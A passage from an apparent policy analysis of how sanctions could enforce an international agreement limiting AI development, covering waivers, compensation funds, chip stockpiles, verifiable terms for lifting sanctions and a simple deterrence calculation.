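A waiver would be politically harder to use if the leader had to publish the reasons for it. Requiring the consent of other members would be a stronger restraint, because the leader couldn't accept the criticism and go ahead anyway. A short expiry date would also help, since the leader would have to defend the waiver again every few months.

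#### Compensation

Compensation could weaken the demand for exemptions. Carter promised to buy grain from farmers but still lost their support, so companies would need to believe that the money would arrive. Members could pay into a fund before anyone breaks the agreement. As an invented example, a 2 percent levy on $500 billion of yearly chip sales would raise $10 billion a year, which would cover a $40 billion loss after four years.

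Such a fund shifts the loss to other people without reducing it. A stockpile of the component could reduce the loss, because data-centre companies could keep building while other manufacturers expanded. Buying the stockpile in advance would also show possible violators that the members were prepared for a long dispute. No sender has tried the fund or the stockpile for AI, so both ideas are inferences from how those who bore losses behaved in earlier cases.

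#### Terms for lifting

The target has no reason to comply unless it knows what it must do to end the sanctions. Finke recommends that conditions for relaxing limits on AI be easy to verify, and the same should apply to conditions for lifting sanctions. "Delete the model" is a bad condition because inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy. They can more easily check that the target has closed the data centre, put its chips under monitoring and admitted inspectors for a year.

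Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that uses force must state publicly what would make it stop, but the draft sets no similar rule for sanctions. Without one, a sanction that began as enforcement could continue because domestic manufacturers profit from it or because a president fears looking weak. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, for example, stayed in force against Russia for about two decades after Russians became free to emigrate. If sanctions ended automatically once inspectors certified compliance, a leader would not have to defend the decision to lift them.

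If sanctions ended the moment the target complied, however, cheating would still be a good bet, as Iklé warned. A country would keep its gain if it wasn't caught and be back where it started if it was. The agreement could set a minimum period for sanctions, such as six months, and end them on a fixed date if the target has complied by then. In the example with a gain of 30 and an 80 percent chance of detection, sanctions over those six months would have to cost the violator at least 7.5, and the other members would have to maintain them throughout, even after it had complied.
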